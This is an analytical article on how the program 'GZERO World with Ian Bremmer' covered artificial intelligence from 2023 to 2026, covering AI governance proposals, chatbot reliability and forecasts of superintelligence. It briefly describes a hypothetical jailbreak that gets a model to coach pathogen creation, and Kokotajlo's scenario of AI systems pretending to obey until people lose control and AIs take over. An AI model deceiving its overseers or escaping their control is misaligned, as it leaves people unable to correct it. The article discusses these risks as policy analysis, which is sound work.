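# Artificial intelligence on "GZERO World with Ian Bremmer", 2023 to 2026

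## The program, its host and the 2023 plan he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman

*GZERO World with Ian Bremmer* is a weekly American television program on world affairs, with a podcast of the same name. Public-television stations across the United States carry it. Since 2023 its host, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, has often discussed artificial intelligence (AI), mainly asking who has power over the technology and who could make rules for those who do.

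WNET's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer to air nationwide on public television* (2018) announced a half-hour series of interviews and puppet satire, and the format has hardly changed. In GZERO World's 26-minute, 46-second episode *AI Goes to War* (2026), Bremmer opens with a monologue on the Pentagon's spending on AI, then interviews a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the subject. "Puppet Regime", a sketch in which puppets play world leaders, follows. Some episodes also include a short second report. GZERO World's *The Human Cost of AI* (2025) has both an interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a conversation about what spies can teach people about negotiating. Half an hour is short for all this, and the podcast carries what Bremmer calls "extended versions" of the interviews in GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*.

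WNET's New York station THIRTEEN presents the program, and American Public Television distributes it to other stations. The lead sponsor is Prologis, a logistics real-estate company. GZERO Media and WNET Group's *GZERO WORLD with Ian Bremmer Premieres Season 6 on Public Television* (2023) also lists Cox Enterprises and several private donors as funders of the 2023 season, and puts AI first among the season's themes. A WNET Group release for another season also names the Carnegie Corporation of New York as a funder.

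Microsoft is not on the 2023 list, but it has a long partnership with GZERO Media, the company that makes the program. The two launched an event series called Global Stage in 2020, according to GZERO Media's *Global Stage virtual events return this fall*, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sat on the panel of GZERO Media's *Global Stage AI for Good Summit* in July 2026. The partnership is relevant here because Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote the 2023 plan with Bremmer, later went to work for Microsoft.

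Bremmer is the founder and president of Eurasia Group, a political risk consulting firm, and GZERO Media is its subsidiary. The name plays on the G7 and the G20. Bremmer uses "G-Zero" to describe a world in which the order built after the Second World War is breaking down and such summits have less influence than they once had. He uses "technopolar world" to describe one in which large technology companies have filled part of the gap and now hold powers that only states once held. Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of AI* defines a technopolar order as one in which influence, which used to come from territory and armies, comes from control over data, algorithms and servers.

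Bremmer has also had a formal part in the politics he reports on. The United Nations announced a new advisory body on the international governance of AI on 26 October 2023 (*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members*, 2023). The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Bremmer alongside executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months before the announcement, he had published a proposal for how the world should govern AI.

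### The AI power paradox

The proposal appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* on 16 August 2023. Bremmer's co-author, Suleyman, had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI. ChatGPT had made large language models famous the winter before. These AI systems learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and most chatbots are built on them. Some researchers expected work on them to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

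*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) uses its title to mean that AI changes so fast that governing it gets harder while governments are still working on the problem. Bremmer explained the title somewhat differently when the journalist Walter Isaacson asked him about it in an interview for *Amanpour and Company* (PBS, *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI*, 2023). He said that every head of state now treated AI as a top priority, yet private companies had sovereignty over it. Most of the article's argument depends on this second meaning, that governments must govern AI while companies hold the knowledge and control of it.

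Isaacson had just seen the film *Oppenheimer*, and he asked why AI would be harder to regulate than the atom bomb. Bremmer replied that only governments could build a bomb, because it needs rare material and a great deal of expertise, while AI could reach anyone with a decent computer. He also said that Washington and Moscow talked to each other despite their hatred because both feared a nuclear war.

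An AI model is a file that people can copy or steal. According to the article, Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with free, downloadable models less than one-sixtieth its size. Export controls on advanced chips can slow a country that wants to train a powerful model, but they do little once the model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

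Civil and military uses of AI are also hard to separate, whereas a nuclear treaty can distinguish a power station from a warhead, at least roughly. The systems that drive cars can drive tanks, in Bremmer and Suleyman's example, and a program that diagnoses diseases might help someone design a new one. Companies guard their computing power and algorithms so closely that they alone understand most of what they are making, and a government inspector would hardly know what to look for.

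Bremmer and Suleyman notice a tension in their case but do not resolve it. If a handful of companies control everything about AI, governments at least have a short list of firms to regulate. But if anyone can copy a powerful model, the list is endless, and giving Google or OpenAI a role in governance does nothing about a stranger who downloads one. Bremmer and Suleyman think either future is possible and conclude that the AI revolution will take place outside government in both. That may be right, but the two futures call for very different institutions, and their plan has to work for both.

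### Five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman call their approach "technoprudentialism". It is modeled on "macroprudential" rules, which protect the financial system as a whole without stopping its growth. A technoprudential policy would similarly reduce the risks AI poses to world stability while leaving room for innovation. They propose five principles to guide it.

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI governance should be precautionary, because some harms from AI could be both enormous and irreversible. A developer would have to show that a system is safe above some threshold, so the government would not have to wait for an accident and then prove that it is unsafe. They also argued that governance should be agile, and cited the European Union's AI Act as a warning. It was to apply in full only from 2026, by which time they predicted the models would have changed beyond recognition.

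By "inclusive", Bremmer and Suleyman mean that technology companies should attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements, while states keep a final veto. Trade unions, scientists and civil-society groups would also have seats. Bremmer was already less sure about companies signing when he spoke to Isaacson. He said he did not know whether they should be treaty signatories, only that governments could not drive the process alone.

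"Impermeable" is the most demanding of the five. With climate change, every ton of carbon one country saves helps a little, even if its neighbor saves none. Bremmer and Suleyman think AI safety is different because a single dangerous model from the worst-governed country could do harm everywhere. They say the rules must therefore cover the whole world and the whole supply chain, from the chip factory to the user, and that joining must be easy and leaving must carry serious consequences. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the technology, since a regime without gaps is very unlikely if models are as easy to copy as they say. They also offer no fallback for a world in which some countries stay out.

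Finally, the rules should be targeted. Disinformation needs different tools from a system that might escape human control. The best place to step in is sometimes where a company collects data and sometimes where a manufacturer sells advanced chips. Regulators would need direct access to the main models and staff skilled enough to use that access.

### Three institutions, and one flaw

Bremmer and Suleyman want to build at least three institutions on these principles. One is a scientific panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments regular assessments of climate science. Bremmer argues that 193 countries now agree on how much the planet has warmed, despite all the disinformation, because they set up a common body to find out. The AI panel would likewise report on what AI can do, what it might do next and its risks. Suleyman wanted the panel to do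 more. He told Isaacson it would have access to all the largest laboratories, test and audit their models, look at their training data and tell competing companies about the weaknesses it found. Such a panel would be closer to an inspectorate than to the climate panel, which assesses research that others publish.

Bremmer and Suleyman propose something like arms control for the United States and China, in which the two governments would agree on limits and a third party would help police them. Although they dismiss the nuclear comparison as out of date, they borrow the method of nuclear arms control for hardware, the one part of AI that resembles uranium. Inspectors can count advanced chips and find data centers, but they cannot count copies of a file.

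The last institution, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would deal with emergencies. It is modeled on the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weak points in the world's financial system and coordinate what to do about them. The new board would do the same for AI, and would deal directly with the biggest technology companies, as financial regulators do with banks that are too important to fail. Bremmer compared it to the response to the crash of 2008. The board's power would go well beyond coordination, because if someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, it could take the model down or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this means some online censorship.

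An invented case shows how the parts would fit together. Suppose that a popular language model has a flaw: with a certain way of phrasing requests, a user can get past its safeguards, and it will then coach a person with no training in biology through making a dangerous pathogen. (Suleyman told Isaacson that he had seen experimental tests of language models as coaches for bioweapons.)

The panel's testers find the flaw during an audit. They work out how much real help the model gives and whether other companies' models share the weakness, and they warn those companies, including foreign ones, so they can fix it. Suleyman said President Biden had proposed this kind of sharing at a White House meeting with AI companies. However, a hostile reader can also learn what to try from a warning precise enough to let a rival repair its model.

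Washington and Beijing then agree that developers in both countries must block this sort of help, including in open-source models. The article names chemical and biological weapons as a subject on which the two should want to cooperate. Checking compliance is harder, because monitors who watch chips and data centers can see that somebody is training a large model, but not whether it will answer questions about pathogens.

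If someone posts a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, the Geotechnology Stability Board calls the company hosting the file and has it taken down. This could work if the board calls within the hour, but after a week thousands of people may have the file on their own machines. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves write that released models "can and will be everywhere". The board can therefore limit the damage from a leak only if it acts very fast, and most of the burden falls on the panel and the two governments, which must catch the flaw before release.

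Bremmer and Suleyman condensed their argument for the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2023. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* kept the five principles but left out the Geotechnology Stability Board.

### The authors answer their critics

The program discussed the article in a podcast episode on 26 August 2023. Evan Solomon, the publisher of GZERO Media, hosted in place of Bremmer, who had founded the company and appeared as a guest alongside Suleyman. GZERO Media (2023) presented the episode as a discussion of the five principles and of how to regulate AI before it spirals out of control, without stifling innovation. Bremmer and Suleyman faced harder questions from Isaacson and at the Council on Foreign Relations' meeting *The AI Power Paradox*, held in New York in late September 2023, where they shared a stage with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

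The most obvious worry about the plan is that companies would help write their own rules. The article addresses this briefly, saying that states keep the veto and must guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. Bremmer was franker at the Council, where he said of companies and governments ruling together, "I'm not super comfortable with that." He would want something else if there were ten years to get it right and American government were in better shape, but he thought the matter too urgent to wait.

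This argument from speed is weaker than it sounds. The need for speed is a reason for regulators to ask companies what they know, but not to include them among the rule-makers, since a law could make them open their models to inspection, as the article itself requires in its passage on audits. Toner suggested another way to save time, which was to start with existing agencies, so that the aviation regulator handles AI in aircraft and the drug regulator handles AI in medicine, and then see what they don't cover. Suleyman strongly agreed and said that existing regimes could achieve a lot, though they could not yet deal with systems that act on their own or improve their own code. But six weeks earlier he and Bremmer had written that governing AI "means starting from scratch".

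Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, speaking from the audience, made the related complaint that Bremmer and Suleyman had ignored almost a decade of work on AI governance at the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. Bremmer said he knew of that work, but that the leaders of those countries had not made it a priority until 2023, when they suddenly did.

The other problem was that Suleyman was asking for companies to have a place in government while he ran one of them. He and Bremmer disclose this in the article and write that the voluntary safety pledges Inflection had signed are no substitute for binding law. Bremmer defended the collaboration by saying that he is a political scientist, not a technologist, and could not have written the piece alone. Neither Isaacson nor anyone at the Council asked Suleyman directly about his interest. He told the Council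 audience that larger models are easier to control, and said as evidence that none of the known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards worked on his own company's chatbot, Pi, a claim any founder has good reason to make. But he also said that developers should carry a heavier burden of proof and that the industry should go a little slower for the next five years or so, which founders with investors don't usually ask for.

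Microsoft took part in a $1.3 billion funding round in 2023 for Inflection, Suleyman's start-up, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Multiple Inflection AI Leaders*. Seven months after the article came out, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2024), announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that Suleyman would run a new consumer AI division. The plan's technical author thus moved from a start-up to one of the giants that the plan would seat beside governments, though this does not refute anything in the article. He has kept to at least part of the plan. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports him calling on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety and to disclose to third parties how capable their models are.

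Bremmer's fears also differed somewhat from his co-author's. The article lists AI beyond human control, which it calls speculative, among the dangers that any plan must cover. At the Council, Bremmer said he worried that much of the talk about robots taking over the world was "performative", a way to draw attention away from things that companies did not want regulated. He was more troubled by what companies' algorithms were doing to children than by any other effect of AI.

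The remaining question was why China and the United States would agree to inspections. In the summer of 2023 their militaries had no direct high-level talks, as Bremmer told Isaacson, and the article describes two governments that each see AI as a contest with one winner. Bremmer pointed first to the Cold War, when two powers with far less in common and almost no trade with each other still managed to limit their weapons. He also argued that cooperation would serve both countries' interests. He said China is not a rogue state but the developing world's largest creditor, with as much to lose as the United States if the present system breaks down. Both governments, he said, will want to stop a technology that puts power in private hands, just as neither wants cryptocurrencies to replace its own money. He still expected them to cooperate only after "a few slaps in the face", meaning crises caused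 by AI.

By September Bremmer was more hopeful. Washington and Beijing had opened new channels on trade and finance, Chinese diplomats had participated actively in the UN Security Council's first discussion of AI, and he predicted talks on AI that would include companies as well as officials. Suleyman was gloomier about the American controls on chip exports. He called them "a declaration of economic war" and told the audience to expect retaliation, though he also thought the chips gave Washington something to bargain with. Bremmer agreed that they were useful for bargaining but doubted that the controls made sense as a long-term strategy, since a China that built its own chips would depend less on the United States and have less reason to listen to it. The Cold War analogy does not fully fit here, because Washington and Moscow negotiated over weapons that each already had, whereas the United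 States was trying to keep China from getting the means to build the most advanced systems. China may well see an inspection regime as one more way to hold it back. In 2026, in GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer*, a clip from the Munich Security Conference, Bremmer said that there was "literally zero trust" between the two countries on AI.

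## Gary Marcus and the reliability of chatbots, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman published a plan based on the assumption that AI was powerful and would soon be much more so. Three weeks later Bremmer interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who thought chatbots were far less capable than they seemed. Marcus was the guest in GZERO World's *Should We Be Worried About AI?* (2023), first broadcast on 8 September.

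Bremmer opened the episode with his usual subject, saying that the United States still leads the world's security order, that several large economies share leadership of the economic order, and that technology companies will run a digital order that is "right around the corner". Marcus was there to discuss whether chatbots, those companies' best-known product, work.

### "Autocomplete on steroids"

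Marcus began with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Engineers built Siri to do a few things, such as lock a door or report a score, and it doesn't make things up. A chatbot will attempt almost anything. If a user tells it to move money between bank accounts, it may reply that it has done so even though it has no connection to the bank.

Marcus attributed this to the way large language models work. He called them "autocomplete on steroids" because they only predict the next word, even after training on trillions of words. He argued that a model captures relations between words but not between the things the words stand for. His example was a model's false statement that Elon Musk had died in a car crash on 18 March 2018. People have died in Teslas and Musk heads Tesla, so the words often appear together. But running a car company is different from owning the car that crashed, and daily news coverage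 of Musk showed that he was alive. Researchers call false statements that a model presents as fact hallucinations.

Bremmer asked why a company couldn't run the chatbot's answer through a search engine before showing it to the user. Marcus said the two technologies were apples and oranges. In the full podcast version from GZERO Media, Bremmer replied, "We're capable of ordering a fruit salad," arguing that the two could still be used together.

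Marcus replied that Google doesn't judge what is true. It returns links for a person to sort through, and nobody would do that sorting if a chatbot ran the search itself. He said proper checking would mean translating each sentence into logic and comparing it with a database of facts, which AI researchers had been trying to do for 75 years. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, reflexive thinking ("System 1") and slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"). Marcus said that chatbots had only the first kind, and that people were wrong to assume the second would follow.

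Bremmer made the stronger argument in this exchange. A crude check would have caught the false report of Musk's death, even though Marcus showed that a perfect one is hard to build.

Marcus's own remedy was to bring back symbolic AI, which dominated the field in the 1960s and 1970s. In a symbolic system, symbols stand for things and a program manipulates them by fixed rules, as in algebra. It reasons from a limited set of facts and doesn't make things up. But it learns slowly and is cumbersome to use, and most researchers abandoned it for neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from examples. Marcus wanted to combine the two and admitted that nobody really knew how. He compared the field to climbers who have reached one Himalayan peak, see a higher one, and must go back down to reach it. In his comparison, going back down meant moving away from work that was making money.

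Bremmer then asked whether hallucinations would get materially better. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would still hallucinate "unless it involves some radical new machinery", and that GPT-6 would too, if they were just bigger models trained on more data. Bremmer asked whether they would hallucinate to the same degree, since he had seen headlines saying that GPT-4 was much more accurate than its predecessor. Marcus said the gain was marginal, and that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had found GPT-4 more prone than GPT-3.5 to spreading false claims. He suspected that GPT-4 got high marks in law exams because OpenAI had trained it on old papers, though he offered no evidence for this. The television version left out the fruit salad, Kahneman and the whole argument about the degree of hallucination, so its viewers heard Marcus's forecast without Bremmer's challenge to it.

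### The forecasts in late 2026

OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and both hallucinate. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models separately for accuracy and for avoiding hallucinations in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra came second for accuracy in November 2026, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A model can do well on one score and badly on the other, because a model that answers many questions correctly may still guess at the rest. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 30, giving 15 false answers. A second model answers only 60 correctly but declines to answer 35, so it gives five false answers and misleads its users less often. The questions are harder than most that people ask a chatbot, because in its October revision of the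 test, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy.

Marcus's forecast therefore held, but it was cautious. His exception for "radical new machinery" also made it hard to disprove, because he could attribute almost any improvement to new machinery. He seems to have been too pessimistic on Bremmer's question about degree. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of the rise in that Google model's overall score to fewer hallucinations, so a company can reduce them without eliminating them.

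Marcus was less accurate about driverless cars, which he had offered Bremmer as a warning about chatbots. In 2016 he had doubted that they would be on the market soon, because they would always meet scenes that weren't in their training, and in 2023 he thought events had proved him right. A Tesla had recently driven into a jet, and the industry had spent $100 billion, he said, without making a car that people could use reliably. Three years later Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, and its published safety analyses have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Although the cars have become useful, Marcus was right that unusual scenes are hard for them. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards,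 and again in 2025 after some ran into gates and chains.

Marcus's doubts about AI's capacity for deliberate reasoning have held up worst. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and a proof like that requires deliberate reasoning. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that the Lean community certified it the next day.

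In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI could have managed it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. Claude had also relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on a library of two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it over several years. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. He is right about the guidance in this case. But Torres also cites a *Quanta* report that OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, so models do not always need an expert to guide them.

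Lean supports part of what Marcus said in 2023, that a symbolic check is valuable. A language model proposes a step, and Lean applies fixed rules and rejects the step if it doesn't follow, so a hallucinated step can't get through. This combines neural and symbolic AI, and is very close to Bremmer's fruit salad. But Marcus was wrong about the obstacle. He expected the hard part to be translating language into logic, and thought researchers would have to climb back down the mountain to learn how. Instead, language models became good enough to write the logic themselves.

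Lean can check only what someone has stated exactly. No comparable program can confirm that Musk is alive or that medical advice is sound. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Chatbots still guess about ordinary facts, which is consistent with that view.

He claimed a bigger victory in September 2026. ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games, had reported that GPT-6 Astra kept compact symbolic notes on the state and controls of each game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for such methods. The evidence for so strong a claim is thin. Symbolic notes don't show that OpenAI built a separate symbolic reasoner, and Marcus wrote that little was known about how the system works or how robust the ability is.

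### Approval before release

In 2023 Marcus also told Bremmer that every country should have an AI agency or a cabinet-level post to deal with systems this unreliable. Existing agencies would keep their work, but someone would be responsible for looking at all the risks together. He wanted international coordination as well, partly because training a model uses so much energy that it would be a disaster for the climate if 193 countries each set their own requirements.

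Marcus's most specific proposal was modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they can be sold in the United States. Companies could research freely in their own laboratories, but before releasing a system to, say, a hundred million people, they would have to make a safety case setting out the risks and what they were doing about them. Outside scientists could object that this wasn't good enough. His example was ChatGPT plugins, which had led to AutoGPT, a program that could access a user's files and the internet and contact other people. Apple confines each app on its phones to limit the damage it can do, whereas OpenAI had decided by itself that its plugins were fine.

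Marcus's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Bremmer and Suleyman's precautionary principle does, and outside review would be clearly better than letting companies assess themselves. The comparison with medicines is weaker for the test itself. A drug trial measures what one fixed compound does for one disease, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes and its maker can change it at any time. The freedom Marcus gives laboratories is also risky, because a system that can act on the internet may do harm before it has any customers.

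Three years later, Marcus was still asking for outside control of AI. PBS News interviewed him for *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) on the day in September that technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) had already given up waiting for such control and called on the public to stop using generative AI products, though he wrote that he doesn't worry much about human extinction.

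### From one user to a billion

In GZERO Media's *Talking AI*, Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, says that AI's effect on a society depends on whether it lets companies and governments cheaply do to millions of people what used to be too expensive. She thought that arguments over how clever AI is missed this point. Bremmer spoke to her at the Paris Peace Forum for a television episode on the overlooked stories of 2023, and GZERO Media (2023) released the podcast on 23 December.

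Tufekci took hiring as her example. A company uses AI to choose staff, carefully corrects it for bias by race and sex, and tells it to find people like its best current workers. Software can infer from someone's social media posts that they are prone to depression, which no interviewer could see, and the system may reject all such people without anyone having asked it to. Bremmer pointed out that the employer wouldn't even know it was discriminating. An employer could also use such a system deliberately to keep out likely union organizers. Investigating each applicant might once have cost $10,000, but Tufekci said companies will use software that gets it right 80% of the time for ten cents.

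Marcus's argument doesn't account for her example. He treats unreliability as a reason AI may disappoint, but a system that is wrong about one applicant in five can still be worth buying, while the applicants suffer from its mistakes.

Tufekci also suggested a way to govern software that anyone can copy, a problem Bremmer and Suleyman had left open. She said governments can't keep facial recognition from existing, but they can ban it on phones, as they ban heavy metals in food. Banning a use is easier than tracking copies of a model, at least when the user is a company that regulators can locate. It helps less when the government itself wants the tool. Tufekci had no favorite regulation, but she was encouraged that so many governments were trying something and expected to revise it. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, had told her how hard it is to add guardrails once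 companies are making money.

*AI Goes to Work* (2024), GZERO World's main AI episode of that year, was broadcast on 2 February and featured interviews Bremmer had recorded at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The psychologist Adam Grant told him that AI would not replace people's jobs immediately and that the worst performers gain most from it. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar said that experts had worried too much about extinction in 2023 and were backing away from it, since it took "so many fantastical assumptions" to get to AI taking over the world. Bremmer asked why they would back away when they knew no more about the next ten years than they had a year before. Azhar suggested that they had begun talking to people outside their field, but admitted that this was only a hypothesis. Azhar's account has not held up well, as Marcus's call for a boycott quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic,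 who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Azhar correctly expected closed models, which companies run on their own computers, to outperform open ones, which anyone can download. In October 2026 the best open model was 12 points behind the leader in Artificial Analysis's overall index, up from 3. For now, that gap favors the future in which governments have a short list of companies to regulate.

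The historian Yuval Noah Harari doubted that people would keep control of AI. He spoke to Bremmer before an audience at the 92nd Street Y in New York, where they also discussed Ukraine, Israel and his new children's book. A clip from the interview, GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), is dated 12 March. In the longer podcast, GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, he argued that AI is the first technology that can take power from human beings. His examples were autonomous weapons, which can pick whom to attack as an atom bomb can't, and language models, which can compose a story as a printing press can't. He compared the AI of 2024 to an amoeba and thought it might reach the equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus rex in only ten years.

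Harari feared most for democracy, which he described as a conversation. He said AI can now converse with endless patience, learn what moves a person and fake intimacy. Someone who argues with a bot about climate change will never change its mind, and every minute helps it refine its case. Hundreds of millions of such bots could destroy people's trust in one another. Bots don't need to tell the truth to do this, so the unreliability Marcus complained about would not prevent it. When Bremmer said that social media was already doing this, Harari agreed, and said it could be no coincidence that conversation was breaking down just as information technology reached its peak, but he gave no evidence that the technology was the cause.

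Harari thought dictators had an even worse problem, because they rule by fear and nobody can send an AI to the Gulag or threaten its family. Bremmer said this was one reason China regulated AI much more strictly, and Harari replied that its leaders were "terrified". But Harari's examples are also consistent with a view closer to Bremmer's, that much of the power Harari sees passing to machines may be passing to the people who own them. A company chooses what its social media algorithm promotes, and an army decides to deploy an autonomous weapon.

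## The 2025 episodes: Daniel Kokotajlo, Tristan Harris and Geoffrey Hinton

In May 2025 Bremmer interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who thought that within a few years power could pass to machines, as Harari feared, or to the few people who control them. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, risking millions of dollars in equity, according to 80,000 Hours. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group that makes forecasts about AI.

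### A scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. It predicts that AI's impact over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo described this scenario on the GZERO World episode *The Race to Superintelligence* (2025). In it, companies try hardest to automate programming, because that speeds up their own research. During 2027 AI takes over the research as well, so each generation of systems designs the next and progress becomes far faster. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

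From there the scenario has two endings. In one, people never learn to control systems smarter than themselves, and within a couple of years AIs that don't care about humanity run the world. In the other, they do, and the result is "a utopia of sorts" in which whoever controls the AIs effectively runs society, an extreme version of Bremmer's technopolar world. Kokotajlo said that this would currently be a company's chief executive, or perhaps the president if he intervened, and that neither was acceptable in a democracy.

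Bremmer devoted his monologue to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability in every area, and noted that experts disagree about how to recognize it. Suleyman's test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million on its own, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's is whether a robot can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Kokotajlo defined AGI as an AI that can do every cognitive task. He put the chance of it arriving within five or six years at about 80%, but within twenty years at only about 90%, reasoning that if it doesn't come soon, something has probably stopped it. Bremmer said that "virtually every AI expert" thought AGI was coming fast, which overlooked the doubts of Marcus, his guest in 2023.

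Kokotajlo argued that neither OpenAI nor any other company was ready for what it was trying to build. He said nobody knew how to keep control of AIs that are smarter than people, and most of the researchers working on the problem didn't expect to solve it in time. Nor had the companies worked out who should control such systems. They were focused on beating each other, he said, and told the public little about where their own researchers thought this was heading.

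Bremmer found it hard to believe that the companies would be so careless of their own future, because the people running them would face the consequences in a couple of years, while Exxon's executives in the 1970s could leave theirs to another generation. Kokotajlo replied that each chief executive thinks the world will be safest if he builds AGI first. In his account, the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI reasoned that AGI might end the human race or make somebody a dictator, so they should build it before anyone else did. This reasoning explains, as greed alone does not, why people who fear the technology keep building it.

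Bremmer then pointed out that the companies would be "right before they're wrong". They would grow richer and more powerful for several years, and would have every reason to reject Kokotajlo's warning until it was too late. Kokotajlo agreed. He said that people mostly fix problems after they happen, and that nobody put seat belts in cars until many people had died in crashes. But after a car crash, everyone else can still change the rules. If a company loses control of superintelligent systems, there may be nobody left with the power to correct the mistake. The systems might also have been pretending to obey until then, so the company would have seen no smaller accidents to learn from.

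Kokotajlo's immediate remedy was transparency. Companies would publish the goals and values they were trying to give their AIs, so that outsiders could compare these with how the AIs behave. They would also publish safety cases explaining how they meant to achieve those goals, so that scientists could criticize them. Marcus had wanted a safety case to be a condition of release. Kokotajlo's version is easier to enact but weaker, since a company could publish a bad plan and carry on. He presented it as a first step that would give the public and the government enough information to end the race.

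### The forecast eighteen months later

Kokotajlo told Bremmer that if he could write the scenario again, he would put the exciting events in 2028. He and his co-authors later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. (A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still expect the event to come after it.)

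The forecast has since moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By April Kokotajlo had moved his own median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

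The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, calculate that this puts the world five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

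METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the five-month lead would probably disappear. The new evidence had also surprised the forecasters, who three months earlier had used their most aggressive model to put its chance at less than 4%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains unconvinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance that AI research speeds itself up and takes off within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The scenario's timing has nevertheless held up much better than it seemed to in January. The evidence about timing doesn't show whether people will lose control, which Kokotajlo still thinks is probable unless the companies slow down substantially.

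### Harris on what drives the companies

Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, explained the race in more detail. GZERO Media (2025) dated the podcast of his episode 25 October 2025, and KPBS, San Diego's public station, showed the television version on 30 October (*The Dangers of Unchecked AI*, 2025). A listing for 26 December is for a repeat.

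In GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), Harris said that the prize for the companies was to reach AGI first and "own the world economy". Bremmer objected that this was a very distant goal for a company worried about its next round of funding. Harris then described a cycle that connects the funding to the goal. A company releases an impressive model, which attracts hundreds of millions of users. It shows both to investors, who give it billions of dollars. The money buys computing power and the best engineers, while the users supply training data. The company uses all of these to build a better model, and the cycle starts again.

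The cycle explains why a company might neglect more useful work. Bremmer asked why American companies weren't concentrating on industry, as Chinese companies were. Harris said that a company that applied its AI only to factories would fall behind in the race to build the leading model and lose its investors. In the longer podcast, GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, he added that the companies had raised so much money that only a "God in the box" could justify their valuations. When Bremmer asked whether Harris believed that himself, Harris answered that the companies did.

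Harris and Bremmer disagreed about whether AI is a tool. Harris said that people can use a hammer for good or evil, but that AI is like a hammer that can think about hammers at a PhD level, invent better ones and copy itself. He called it "an intelligent species that we are birthing". Bremmer replied that it was still a tool, because it responded to incentives that people with profit motives had programmed into it. Harris went on to discuss incentives without defending his comparison.

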